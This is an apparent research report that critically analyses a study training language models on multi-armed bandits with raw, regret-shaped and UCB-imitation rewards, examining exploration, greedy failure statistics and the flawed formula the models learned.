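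| B's payoff in 90% of instances | B's payoff in 10% of instances | Pulls needed, raw reward | Pulls needed, regret-shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.5 | more than 0.3 | more than 9 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | more than 1.8 | more than 9 |
| −9.5 | 0.6 | more than 900 | more than 9 |

With discounting, the sum of the discount weights replaces T. For a discount factor of 0.95, this sum never exceeds 20. In the last row, trying B would therefore never be worthwhile under the raw reward, but it would be under the regret-shaped reward in episodes of at least twelve pulls.

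Chen and colleagues write that the regret-shaped reward becomes equivalent to the raw reward as the variance of the payoffs decreases. In this example, the payoffs have no variance within an instance, but the two rewards still aren't equivalent.

### When the claim holds

The claim is correct if the agent knows its instance, since always pulling the best arm is then optimal under either reward. It is also correct for an agent that has to learn, if every instance has the same range or the agent knows the range from the start. Chen and colleagues test their models on a family of bandits in which one arm pays out with probability p and all the others with probability p − 0.2. The range is always 0.2, so dividing by it multiplies everything by 5. But they consider this family unsuitable for training, because a policy could try the arms in turn until it found one averaging above 0.5.

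The range varies in both families they train on. In one, the five hidden averages are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so the range averages 2.33 with a standard deviation of 0.86. An instance whose range is one standard deviation below average gets about 2.2 times the weight of an instance one standard deviation above. In the other family, the averages are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the corresponding ratio is about 1.7. These ratios are small compared with the 30 and 100 in the counterexample, so the distortion is probably mild. Its direction isn't obvious, because dividing by the range gives more weight to instances whose arms are close together. Those arms take more pulls to tell apart, but there is less to gain from telling them apart.

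The worst arm sets the scale for all the others, even if the agent quickly learns to avoid it. If arm 0 in the five-armed example averaged −9 instead of 0, the range would be 10.1, and the difference in score between arms 2 and 4 would fall from 0.18 to 0.02. An agent that settled on arm 4 too early would lose the same raw reward as before, but in training that mistake would count about a ninth as much relative to mistakes in other instances.

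Lidayan and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping over histories is the only kind of added reward that keeps the best learner the same in every learning problem. Changing the raw reward to a regret-shaped one is not shaping of that kind, so any guarantee that the best policy stays the same has to come from the particular family of instances. A designer who wants scores of moderate size without risking a change in the best policy could divide by one number for the whole family, such as its average range. This would keep the raw reward's best policy and all the noise reduction from using hidden averages, but the scores would no longer stay between 0 and 1.

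### How an exploratory pull scores

Even if every instance had the same range, the designer would be scoring each pull using the arms' hidden averages, which the agent doesn't know. Suppose the agent in the five-armed example pulls arm 0 again after seeing one payoff of −0.249. An agent that knew how the first training family generates its instances would put the chance that arm 0 is better than arm 4 at about 10 percent, so checking could be sensible if enough pulls remain. But arm 0's hidden average is 0, the lowest of the five, so the pull scores 0, the same as if the agent had chosen the arm for no reason. Checking can improve only the scores of later pulls, and only if the agent uses what it learned.

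An exploratory pull that lands on a good arm scores well immediately under the regret-shaped reward. Arm 2 looks worse than arm 4 in the agent's summary, but pulling it scores 1. With the raw reward, the same pull might have returned a bad payoff and made the agent less likely to try that arm again. So the regret-shaped reward isn't biased against exploratory pulls as such. Averaged over the instances that fit what the agent has seen, the immediate score reflects the arm's expected payoff, as the raw reward does, apart from the rescaling. Neither reward adds anything for the information gained.

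Lidayan and colleagues give a way to describe the missing part. They treat learning itself as a decision problem, a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the state includes both the agent's physical situation s and its history h. The value V*(s, h) is the expected return of the best possible learner from that point on. They split it into two parts:

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

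where h_0 is the history at the very start, before the agent has learned anything. The value of opportunity is what the physical situation would be worth to an agent with only its initial beliefs. The value of information is the difference that the observations make to its expected return. Observations with no use in later decisions have no such value. Someone who watches random television images adds to their history without becoming better at anything.

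In a bandit, pulling an arm doesn't change the environment's state. For a given number of remaining pulls, the value of opportunity is therefore the same whatever the agent did before, and a pull can affect later rewards only through what the agent learns from it.

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has better food with probability 0.1, worth 150 per step, and otherwise has none. Moving between the plants costs 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, eating at the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. Going to the bush, eating once, and then either staying or returning depending on what is there is worth

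$$-5 + 0.95\left[0.1 \times \frac{150}{0.05} + 0.9\left(0 - 5 \times 0.95 + 0.95^2 \times \frac{21}{0.05}\right)\right] \approx 600$$

so the best learner explores first. A caterpillar that planned to stay at the bush whatever it found would expect only 280 from the trip. The other 320 comes from being able to go back if the bush is empty. An algorithm that compares only fixed plans, without allowing for its own later learning, sees 420 for the weed and 280 for the bush and never leaves the weed.

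If the bush is empty, exploring earns about 351 instead of 420, a loss of 69. If the bush has food, exploring earns 2,845, a gain of 2,425. Someone who knew what was in the bush would call the trip a mistake nine times out of ten, but exploring still gains 180 on average, so grading with hindsight doesn't make it a bad policy. However, the training procedure has to credit the trip with everything that happens afterwards, because on the first step alone, going to the bush earns −5 and eating at the weed earns 21. If the discount factor is below about 0.815, the caterpillar does better to stay at the weed.

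So a separate bonus for information isn't strictly necessary. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* argues that agents trained only to maximise reward can learn to explore if the environment has recurring structure, the agents have memory, and training can assign credit over long horizons. Chen and colleagues' setup meets the first two conditions, since the arms keep the same average rewards for a whole episode and the summary serves as memory. Long-horizon credit assignment depends on how well training works, not on the reward formula.

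### Why one step is enough in a known environment

Rewards based on regret are attractive because they can make long-horizon credit assignment seem unnecessary. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) noticed this in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, which studies how developers train systems from human preferences. People compare pairs of short behaviour sequences, and a program infers a reward function from their choices. The usual assumption is that people prefer the sequence with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people more often judge each sequence by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. For instance, if every step has a reward of −1, two sequences of two steps each have the same sum of −2, but most people would prefer one that heads directly for the goal to one that wanders away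 from it.

For a single action, this regret is the negative of the optimal advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here V*(s) is the expected return of the best policy from situation s, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in s and then following the best policy. The advantage is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. In a bandit with known averages, pulling an arm has no effect on the future, so the advantage of arm a is μ_a − μ*.

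If people judge by regret but a developer assumes they judge by summed reward, the program learns an approximation of the optimal advantage and the developer then uses it as a reward. Knox and colleagues show that this mistake would be harmless if the program learned the advantage exactly. The largest reward available in every situation is then 0, so no policy can collect a total above 0, and a policy that always picks an action with reward 0 reaches that total. The best value of every situation is therefore 0, and

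$$Q(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \times 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

for any discount factor. This is potential-based shaping with the ideal potential, the optimal value, so one-step choices are enough and the best policies stay the same. In their tests on small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm also needed less experience with this reward than with the original one.

However, preferences between sequences of equal length reveal the advantage only up to an added constant, and that constant affects the best policy if the agent can decide when an episode ends. If the learned rewards add up to more than 0 along some path that returns to its starting point, an undiscounted agent can repeat that path forever and collect an unlimited total, so it will never finish its task. If every such path adds up to less than 0, the agent will always try to finish, even when it should continue. In 1,080 runs, Knox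 and colleagues compared an agent that maximised the total of the learned rewards with one that always took the action with the highest immediate value. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the predicted direction. Chen and colleagues' bandit episodes avoid the problem because they always last 50 pulls.

The same paper offers an explanation for the common practice of training chat models as if each reply were a separate problem, with a discount factor of 0, although a conversation has many turns. Ignoring later turns would be hard to justify if the learned score were an ordinary reward, but it does no harm if the score is an optimal advantage.

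Apart from its scale and an added constant, the regret-shaped reward is the optimal advantage of an agent that already knows the instance. The argument about immediate rewards no longer works for an agent that has to learn. Suppose the reward is unscaled negative regret in the version of the two-arm example where B gives a reward of 0.4 with probability 0.9 and 1.0 with probability 0.1. Before the agent has tried B, the expected shaped reward is −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05 for pulling A and −0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09 for pulling B, so neither is 0. After one pull of B, the agent knows which arm is better and can get 0 on every pull.

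The best immediate reward therefore depends on what the agent knows, and an action that improves its knowledge also improves its later rewards. An agent that looks only one step ahead prefers A's expected reward of −0.05 to B's −0.09, so it pulls A forever. Over 50 pulls its total regret averages 2.5, compared with 0.09 if it had tried B once.

For one-step choices to be sufficient, the reward would have to measure the learner's shortfall from the best learner instead of from the best arm. In this example, the shortfall would be zero for pulling B first and 0.05 for pulling A first, because pulling A delays the discovery by one pull. Lidayan and colleagues show that an agent's total expected loss compared with the best learner equals the discounted sum of these shortfalls. But to calculate them, the designer must already know how the best learner behaves, while calculating regret relative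 to the best arm requires only the hidden averages.

With that simpler regret, exploring pays only if later rewards count, which they do at Chen and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95.

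## What happened when language models were trained on a regret-shaped reward?

Chen and colleagues trained both sizes of Qwen 2.5 separately with the raw reward and the regret-shaped reward, keeping almost everything else the same. Comparing the two trained models tests the effect of the reward, but most of the paper's evidence of greed comes from comparing a trained model with the untrained one, which tests the effect of training as a whole.

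The figures below come from the September 2025 preprint. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026. In the abstract of the ICLR version, Chen and colleagues repeat word for word that trained agents are more prone to "early catastrophic failure" than untrained ones.

### How the training worked

Each training step produces 3,200 replies, one for every pull. A reply can be up to 1,024 tokens long, because the model writes out its reasoning before it names an arm. The model receives the reward for the pull at the reply's last token.

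Chen and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method with two additions. A second network, the critic, predicts future reward from the current summary, and its prediction serves as the baseline. PPO also limits each update, so that the model gains nothing from changing a token's probability by more than about 20 percent at once. Seen from the start of a reply, the credit for pull t is

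$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (0.95 \times 0.95)^k\,\delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + 0.95\,V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

Here o_t is the summary before pull t, V is the critic's prediction, and δ_t measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. One factor of 0.95 is the discount. The other reduces noise by relying more on the critic and less on what happened many pulls later. In the credit for an exploratory pull, the δ from ten pulls later counts for 36 percent of its size, and the δ from thirty pulls later counts for about 5 percent. The pull gets credit for more distant benefits mainly through the critic, which has to learn to assign higher values to more informative summaries.

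The regret-shaped reward replaces r_t in this formula, so it also changes what the critic learns to predict. The one other difference between the two training runs is how they score invalid replies. An invalid reply scores zero under the regret-shaped reward, but raw payoffs can be negative, so Chen and colleagues subtract 0.5 for an invalid reply under the raw reward. This difference probably matters little once the model has learned to answer in the right format.

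They trained separate models on each of their two bandit families. In the Gaussian family, the averages are normally distributed, and each payoff adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the Bernoulli family, the averages lie between 0 and 1, and every payoff is either 0 or 1. The tests covered 15 kinds of bandit, and every model faced the same 64 instances of a given kind. Each test episode lasted 300 pulls, six times as long as a training episode. Their example prompt doesn't include the number of pulls remaining, so the model can't plan to explore less as the end approaches.

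### Greedy frequency and suffix failure

A single test of this kind takes 19,200 model replies, which is expensive, and average payoffs are a noisy measure of how well an agent explores. Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues faced the same problem in *Can large language models explore in-context?* and used other statistics that reveal failures to explore in fewer and shorter runs. Chen and colleagues adopted two of these statistics.

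Greedy frequency at pull t is the share of pulls up to t in which the agent chose the arm with the best average so far. Suffix failure at pull t is the share of episodes in which the agent never chose the best arm from pull t to the end:

$$\mathrm{SuffixFail}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,a_k^{(i)} \neq a_*^{(i)} \ \text{for all } k = t, \dots, T\,\big]$$

N is the number of episodes, T is their length, a_k is the arm chosen at pull k, and a_* is the arm with the highest hidden average. In these tests, suffix failure at pull 150 means the agent never chose the best arm in the second half of the episode.

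The suffix failure rate separates simple algorithms well. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran each algorithm 1,000 times on a five-armed bandit where the best arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. Over the second half of each run's 100 pulls, the greedy rule had a suffix failure in 48 percent of runs and UCB in 2 percent.

But a low failure rate doesn't show that an agent explores well. An agent that picked arms at random would learn nothing, yet its failure rate would be practically zero because it would almost never go 150 pulls without choosing the best arm. The rate also includes failures that lose very little reward, such as settling on the second-best arm when its average is close to the best arm's. In Chen and colleagues' Gaussian family, that gap is less than 0.1 in about 11 percent of instances.

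A suffix failure can also be temporary. Suppose UCB with C = 0.5 has pulled the best arm once and received −1, while another arm averages 0.5. The best arm's bonus grows so slowly that UCB would return to it only after about 10,000 pulls. In a test of 300 pulls, this counts as a suffix failure, even though UCB eventually returns to every arm.

### Results for the larger model

The table gives the results for 7-billion-parameter models that Chen and colleagues trained and tested on the Gaussian family. The percentages come from their paper. The episode counts, significance tests and other calculations based on them are original to this report.

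| Agent | Average payoff, 300 pulls | Best arm chosen, 300 pulls | Greedy frequency, 50 pulls | Greedy frequency, 300 pulls | Suffix failure at pull 150 | Failed episodes out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 48.7% | 65.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Raw reward | 1.01 | 79.8% | 78.3% | 91.7% | 4.7% | 3 |
| Regret-shaped reward | 1.01 | 81.1% | 83.7% | 95.8% | 6.2% | 4 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 95.4% | 4.7% | 3 |
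| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 71.7% | 90.0% | 98.3% | 25.0% | 16 |

Training with either reward raised the average payoff from 0.79 to 1.01 per pull, or by about 66 over a 300-pull episode. Much of this gain came from exploiting more. About 104 of the untrained model's 300 pulls were non-greedy, and 78 of those came after pull 50, when it usually had enough evidence to concentrate on the better arms. The untrained model exploited too little, so the increase in greedy pulls is partly what the designer wanted.

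The untrained model's lack of suffix failures is less impressive for the same reason. An agent that chooses against the current averages in nearly a third of its later pulls will sometimes pull the best arm, whether or not it is exploring deliberately. Epsilon-greedy, which picks a random arm 10 percent of the time and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average so far, also had no suffix failures, although its average payoff was only 0.90. Almost any training that taught the model to settle on one arm would have made some suffix failures possible.

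The greedy rule earned the same average payoff as the trained models but failed in a quarter of its episodes. It does very well when its early estimates are right, and 300 pulls are too few for its failures to outweigh those gains. So Chen and colleagues can't tell from the average payoff alone whether training produced careful exploration or early commitment that happened to be right.

Chen and colleagues therefore also looked at how the choices varied between episodes. In the untrained model, the share of pulls going to the best arm was roughly normally distributed, with most episodes near the middle. After training, the distribution had two peaks, one near 100 percent and one near zero. A good algorithm would produce the first peak after finding the best arm quickly. The second is a sign of early exploitation, and they regard the two-peaked pattern as characteristic of the greedy rule.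 They describe it as an effect of training in general and don't single out the regret-shaped reward.

The models' written reasoning is consistent with these results. After training on either bandit reward, the models mostly followed a template of comparing the arms' averages and choosing the highest. When they explored, they usually cited uncertainty about an arm, and sometimes made a calculation similar to UCB's.

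### Three episodes against four

Suffix failure at pull 150 occurred in 3 of 64 episodes (4.7 percent) with the raw reward and 4 of 64 (6.2 percent) with the regret-shaped reward. A single lucky payoff in one episode could have removed the difference. Taken separately, three failures are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 13 percent, and four with a rate of about 2 to 15 percent, so it would take many more episodes to tell with confidence whether the failure rates differ.

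The trained model failed on four instances and the untrained model on none. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.12, the probability of a split at least this uneven if both models had the same failure rate. A paired test is more suitable because both models played the same 64 instances, but it gives almost the same result. Only one model failed on each of the four instances, and if both models were equally likely to fail, the probability that all four failures would come from the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

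Chen and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models to copy UCB, one of them with the imitation reward, and each failed in at least four episodes. All four trained models therefore failed more often than the untrained one, which makes chance a less plausible explanation. This is weaker evidence than four independent experiments would provide, because the test instances were the same each time. Together with the rise in greedy frequency, however, it supports the claim that training makes this model more likely to abandon the best arm.

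Chen and colleagues also write that the trained models had more suffix failures than the theoretically optimal algorithms. They did have more than Thompson sampling, which had none. Thompson sampling draws a plausible average for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. But at pull 150, the model trained on raw rewards failed as often as UCB, and the regret-shaped model failed in one more episode. At pull 50, the raw-reward model had one failure, while UCB and the regret-shaped model had two each. Both models failed far less often than the greedy rule, which had sixteen failures. The difference between sixteen failures and four is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

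### A larger difference in greedy frequency

The stronger evidence against the regret-shaped reward at this model size is the difference in greedy frequency after 300 pulls, which was 95.8 percent for the regret-shaped model and 91.7 percent for the raw-reward model. That means the regret-shaped model made about 13 non-greedy pulls in an average episode, and the raw-reward model about 25.

Most of the difference in exploration between the two models came after the first 50 pulls. In those 50, the regret-shaped model made about 8 non-greedy pulls and the raw-reward model about 11. In the remaining 250, the regret-shaped model made about 4 and the raw-reward model about 14. UCB, an algorithm designed for the task, made about 8 and then 5, so the regret-shaped model explored at nearly the same rate. The greedy rule made five non-greedy pulls, all at the start, because it has to try every arm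 once before it has averages to compare.

On the family the regret-shaped model was trained for, the raw-reward model's extra exploration made little visible difference to its results. After pull 50, the raw-reward model's average payoff was about 1.05 and the regret-shaped model's was about 1.04, a difference within rounding error. The regret-shaped model chose the best arm slightly more often, in about 85 percent of these pulls compared with 84 percent for the raw-reward model.

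Even the difference in greedy frequency is based on one reported model for each reward. Each percentage covers many thousands of choices, so more test episodes would probably not change it much. However, reinforcement learning can give different results with a different random seed, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how large this variation is. The gap of four percentage points might therefore come from the reward or from variation between runs.

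### The smaller model gives the opposite order

The 3-billion-parameter models in the next table had the same training and the same test instances.

| Agent | Average payoff, 300 pulls | Best arm chosen, 300 pulls | Greedy frequency, 50 pulls | Greedy frequency, 300 pulls | Suffix failure at pull 150 | Failed episodes out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.43 | 32.7% | 85.9% | 67.8% | 12.5% | 8 |
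| Raw reward | 0.69 | 49.1% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 7.8% | 5 |
| Regret-shaped reward | 0.75 | 56.9% | 77.7% | 71.5% | 1.6% | 1 |

Here the regret-shaped model was less greedy than the raw-reward model, failed less often, and earned more. This suggests that the regret-shaped reward doesn't have a general tendency to cause early exploitation. However, the difference in failures, one with the regret-shaped reward and five with the raw reward, is compatible with chance (p = 0.21). Across both model sizes, there were five failures with the regret-shaped reward and eight with the raw reward.

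The small model already exploited too early before training, which is the problem that training is supposed to cause. In its first 50 pulls, it made the greedy choice 86 percent of the time but chose the best arm only 29 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random choice. Training reduced its failures from eight to five or one. The drop to one has a p-value of 0.03, but one such result isn't surprising with this many possible comparisons.

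The claim that training makes language models abandon exploration holds for the 7-billion-parameter model but not the smaller one, at least when the reward comes from the bandit. Chen and colleagues found that the larger model explored less and less throughout training, while the smaller one first explored more and then less. The starting point seems to matter a lot, because a model that begins by choosing too erratically has to become greedier to improve, while one that commits to poor arms has to become less greedy first.

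The untrained 7-billion-parameter model doesn't explore reliably either. On bandits with ten arms, its rate of choosing the best arm stopped improving early, which Chen and colleagues interpret as committing to an inferior arm. The trained models' performance stayed stable there, even though they were trained only on bandits with five arms.

### Does the regret-shaped reward help learning?

Chen and colleagues report that the regret-shaped reward improved performance in the Gaussian family. The larger model improved only slightly. Its average payoff over the first 50 pulls was 0.84 with the regret-shaped reward and 0.81 with the raw one, and over 300 pulls the two were equal. The smaller model improved more. Its average payoff was 0.75 instead of 0.69, and it chose the best arm in 57 percent of pulls instead of 49 percent. Even so, Chen and colleagues conclude that models of this size struggle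 to learn from bandit rewards, because their performance over 50 pulls barely improved.

The two rewards produced more similar results in the Bernoulli family than in the Gaussian family. Chen and colleagues explain this by the lower variance of the Bernoulli payoffs, which leaves less noise for the regret-shaped reward to remove. This explanation is doubtful because learning depends on the noise relative to the differences between arms. The noise and the hidden averages both have a variance of 1 in the Gaussian family, while in the Bernoulli family the noise has an average variance of 1/6 and the hidden averages have a variance of 1/12. The Bernoulli noise is therefore twice as large relative to the differences the model has to learn, so removing it should help more. The similar results might have another cause, or the advantage in the Gaussian family might be partly luck.

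Chen and colleagues also mention "certain instabilities" when they tested models trained with the regret-shaped reward on bandit families not used in training. With both this reward and the raw reward, the worst results varied more after a switch between the Gaussian and Bernoulli families.

### Noisier bandits

The best evidence for the worry about this proxy comes from tests with noisier payoffs. In one kind of test, Chen and colleagues raised the variance of the payoffs to 3 and also raised the variance of the hidden averages, so the arms stayed about as easy to tell apart. The trained 7-billion-parameter models did well.

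In another kind, the hidden averages were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoffs had a variance of 1, 3 or 5. This is much harder than the Gaussian training family, where the best arm's average exceeds the second-best arm's by 0.67 on average. A gap of that size equals two standard errors after about 18 pulls of each arm. With averages between 0 and 1, the typical gap is only 0.17, and the same standard requires 288 pulls of each arm when the variance is 1 and 1,440 when it is 5. An agent with 300 pulls in total can't expect to identify the best arm reliably, but it can still lose a lot by trusting its early results.

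The trained models performed poorly in these tests as the noise increased, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the models' greedy bias. The model trained on raw rewards began to do slightly better than the others. This would be expected if the regret-shaped reward had taught its model to stop exploring too soon, and the larger model's greedy frequency also supports that explanation.

The comparison also includes models trained to copy UCB, which never received a regret-shaped reward. They were about as greedy as the regret-shaped model, or greedier, and fell behind in the same tests. This suggests that greedy habits hurt performance under heavy noise, whatever their source. Chen and colleagues present the advantage in box plots and call it slight, but give no number or significance test, so the comparison can't show whether the reward caused the habit.

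### Choosing which model to keep

The way Chen and colleagues chose the final model could also have favoured greedy models, regardless of the reward. They saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps, tested the copies, and kept the one with the lowest cumulative regret. With 500 steps, this means choosing among five copies.

Cumulative regret counts all losses equally, so a copy that loses heavily in four episodes but wastes few pulls in the other sixty can end with lower regret than a copy that explores carefully in all of them. For example, the greedy rule earned the same average payoff as UCB over 50 pulls, 0.91, even though it had sixteen suffix failures and UCB had two. If a less greedy copy with slightly higher regret existed, the selection would have discarded it.

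The selection procedure was the same for both rewards, so it doesn't obviously explain a difference between them. But it makes the results less informative about the average result of training, because the reported models are the ones that did best on regret. Reporting suffix failure and greedy frequency for all five copies would show whether the greedy behavior came from training alone or partly from the selection.

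### More greed or more training?

A simpler explanation for the difference between the two rewards is that a less noisy reward may just move the model further in the same direction in the same 500 steps. In the larger model, greedy frequency over the first 50 pulls rose from 49 percent before training to 78 percent with the raw reward and 84 percent with the regret-shaped reward. In the smaller model, it fell from 86 percent to 81 and 78 percent. The regret-shaped reward therefore produced the larger change in both models. It also produced the larger increase in the rate of choosing the best arm, which rose from 45 percent to 61 percent with the raw reward and 64 percent with the regret-shaped reward in the larger model, and from 29 percent to 32 and 39 percent in the smaller one.

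This would explain why the regret-shaped reward made one model greedier and the other less greedy, which a built-in preference for exploitation doesn't explain. The fit is imperfect, because over the full 300 pulls the smaller regret-shaped model's greedy frequency was between those of the untrained and raw-reward models. With only two model sizes, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

Longer training could help distinguish the two explanations. If learning from the raw reward is only slower, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on it for more steps should become as greedy as the regret-shaped model by the time it chooses the best arm equally often. If the regret-shaped reward itself discourages exploration, the model trained on it should still be greedier at equal performance. Testing this would require several training runs with each reward, comparing the models at equal performance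 rather than after the same number of steps.

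## Why did models trained to copy an exploring algorithm explore less than it does?

If it is hard to credit exploration for its later benefits, a designer can instead reward the agent for doing what a good exploring algorithm would do. Chen and colleagues tried such an imitation reward, which they call the algorithmic reward. At every pull, the training program applies UCB to the same summary of pulls and averages that the language model is given. The model gets a reward of 1 if it names the arm UCB would pull and 0 otherwise. They chose UCB as the algorithm to imitate because it always gives the same answer for the same summary and its formula doesn't depend on how the payoffs are distributed.

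With this reward, training no longer has to trace the benefit of an exploratory pull through many later pulls. If UCB's next choice in the five-armed example is arm 2, the model scores 1 for pulling arm 2, even if the payoff is bad, and 0 for staying with arm 4. Chen and colleagues therefore set the discount factor between pulls to zero, so each reply gets credit only for matching UCB's choice on that pull. With a higher discount factor, the model could also gain by settling on one arm, because that produces histories in which UCB is easy to predict.

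The idea has some theory behind it. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, studied a reward of 1 for doing what a deterministic expert did and 0 for anything else. He proved that an agent that earns all but a share κ of this reward has an average true reward per step of at least

$$(1-\kappa)\,R_E - 4\,\tau\,\kappa$$

where R_E is the expert's average, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and τ is roughly the number of steps before the expert's starting point stops mattering. If τ is 10, mismatches in 1 percent of steps could lower the average true reward by up to about 0.4. A few mismatches can therefore be expensive, and a bandit is worse in this respect than the environments Ciosek considers. Its history only gets longer, so the effects of a mistake may never wear off, and his guarantee doesn't apply.

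### How matching UCB becomes a reward for greed

As an episode goes on, UCB's exploration bonuses shrink, so it mostly picks the arm with the best average reward. Chen and colleagues argue that the imitation reward then becomes almost the same as a reward for exploitation, and that picking the best average is easier to learn than UCB's calculation.

Their figures for the Gaussian family show that a greedy model would lose little of the reward. UCB made about 8 non-greedy pulls in the first 50, but 5 of these were the first pulls of each arm, which the greedy rule also makes. The greedy rule would therefore match UCB on about 47 of 50 pulls in the situations UCB reaches, and earn 93 percent of the reward.

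However, a greedy model ends up in different situations, where it can earn much less. In the five-armed example, UCB returns to arm 2 after 14 more pulls of arm 4. A model that stays with arm 4 scores 0 from then on, because arm 2 keeps the higher index until the model pulls it. So the imitation reward penalizes early exploitation only if UCB would correct it within the 50 pulls of a training episode.

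The all-or-nothing reward can also make a model greedier than UCB if the model can't predict UCB exactly. Suppose that in a set of situations the model can't tell apart, UCB picks the arm with the best average 60 percent of the time and one other arm 40 percent of the time. If the model always picks the arm with the best average, its expected reward is 0.6 per pull. If it instead picks the other arm at random 40 percent of the time, its expected reward is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The model therefore gets the most reward by never exploring in these situations, even though UCB often does.

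### The results

The table shows models trained and tested on the Gaussian family, with the same test instances as before.

| Agent | Average payoff, 300 pulls | Best arm chosen, 300 pulls | Greedy frequency, 50 pulls | Greedy frequency, 300 pulls | Suffix failure at pull 150 | Failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB (the teacher) | 1.04 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 95.4% | 4.7% | 3 |
| 7B, imitation reward | 1.05 | 85.7% | 85.4% | 97.0% | 9.4% | 6 |
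| 7B, supervised | 1.05 | 81.3% | 83.5% | 95.5% | 6.2% | 4 |
| 3B, imitation reward | 0.95 | 71.2% | 81.7% | 89.0% | 17.2% | 11 |
| 3B, supervised | 1.04 | 80.8% | 83.5% | 93.9% | 9.4% | 6 |

The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the imitation reward had six suffix failures, and the untrained model had none. A difference this large would be unlikely if both had the same failure rate (p ≈ 0.03), so this is stronger evidence of harm from training than the failure counts for either bandit reward. The evidence that the trained model fails more often than UCB is much weaker, because UCB had three failures and a difference that small could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.5).

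Greedy frequency is better evidence that the model explored less than its teacher, UCB. In 300 pulls, the model made about 9 non-greedy pulls and UCB made about 14. Most of the difference came after pull 50, beyond the length of a training episode, when the model made about 2 non-greedy pulls and UCB made about 5.

Chen and colleagues say that models trained to imitate UCB learn to outperform it by exploiting more. In this family, the model's average payoff is only 0.01 per pull higher than UCB's. The model chose the best arm in 85.7 percent of pulls, against UCB's 80.6 percent, but less exploration can't explain most of that gap. The model made about 5 fewer non-greedy pulls per episode and about 15 more pulls of the best arm. At least 10 of those 15 must come from times when the best arm was in the lead for the model but not for UCB, and different outcomes in just two or three episodes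 could account for them.

The 3-billion-parameter model trained with the imitation reward failed in eleven episodes, compared with eight before training and three for UCB. With the regret-shaped reward, the same model failed in only one, a difference from the imitation result that is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.004), although the imitation reward produced a much higher average payoff (0.95 versus 0.75). The imitation-trained model made about 33 non-greedy pulls per episode, more than twice as many as UCB, but still failed more often, so it seems to have explored the wrong arms.

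### The formula the larger model learned

The imitation reward says nothing about how the model should reason, so the model was free to find its own method. After training on the Gaussian family, 98 percent of the larger model's written explanations mentioned this formula:

$$Q_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(N_t(a)+1)}{N_t(a)}}$$

It looks like UCB, but the logarithm contains the arm's own number of pulls, N_t(a), instead of the total number of pulls, t. An arm's bonus therefore stays the same while the arm isn't pulled, whereas under UCB it keeps growing.

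Suppose that after 50 pulls, a leading arm has averaged 0.9 over 48 pulls and a neglected arm 0.1 over 2. The table includes UCB with both C = 1 and C = 0.5 because the replies that Chen and colleagues print use the first value, but the teacher used the second.

| Rule | Score of leading arm | Score of neglected arm | Next pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, C = 1 | 1.19 | 1.50 | Neglected arm |
| Learned formula, C = 1 | 1.18 | 0.84 | Leading arm |
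| UCB, C = 0.5 (the teacher) | 1.04 | 0.80 | Leading arm |

Under the learned formula, the neglected arm's score stays at 0.84. The leading arm's score falls as it gets more pulls, but only towards its average of 0.9. While that average holds, the model never retries the neglected arm, even if that arm is the best one and its two low payoffs were bad luck.

The teacher would also stay with the leading arm at pull 50 and return to the neglected arm only after about 380 pulls. Both rules would therefore produce a suffix failure in a 300-pull test, although the teacher's would be temporary.

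The larger model trained on the Bernoulli family learned an even simpler formula, with a bonus of C/√N_t(a). *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with two arms and payoffs of 0 or 1, rules of this kind stop choosing the better arm with some probability that doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. Their regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of pulls. A larger C makes this failure exponentially rarer, but no fixed C eliminates it. To avoid it, C² has to grow with the logarithm of the run's length, and UCB's log t provides that growth. The proof doesn't directly cover the formula from the Gaussian family, but there too an arm's bonus stays constant while the arm isn't pulled.

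### Why the correct formula disappeared

Chen and colleagues read replies from early in training and found that the model often wrote the correct UCB formula but miscalculated the result, because it was bad at square roots and logarithms. A miscalculation can make the model choose the wrong arm and receive a reward of 0. Because that reward applies to the whole reply, the update makes the correct formula less likely along with the faulty arithmetic. The imitation reward solves the problem of assigning credit between pulls, but not the similar problem of assigning credit within each reply.

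The early reply they print doesn't show this. Every bonus is wrong (for example, 0.302 instead of 0.552 for the leading arm), but the model still names the arm that UCB would choose with either value of C, so the reply would earn a reward of 1. Testing their explanation would require knowing how often miscalculations changed the choice, which they don't report.

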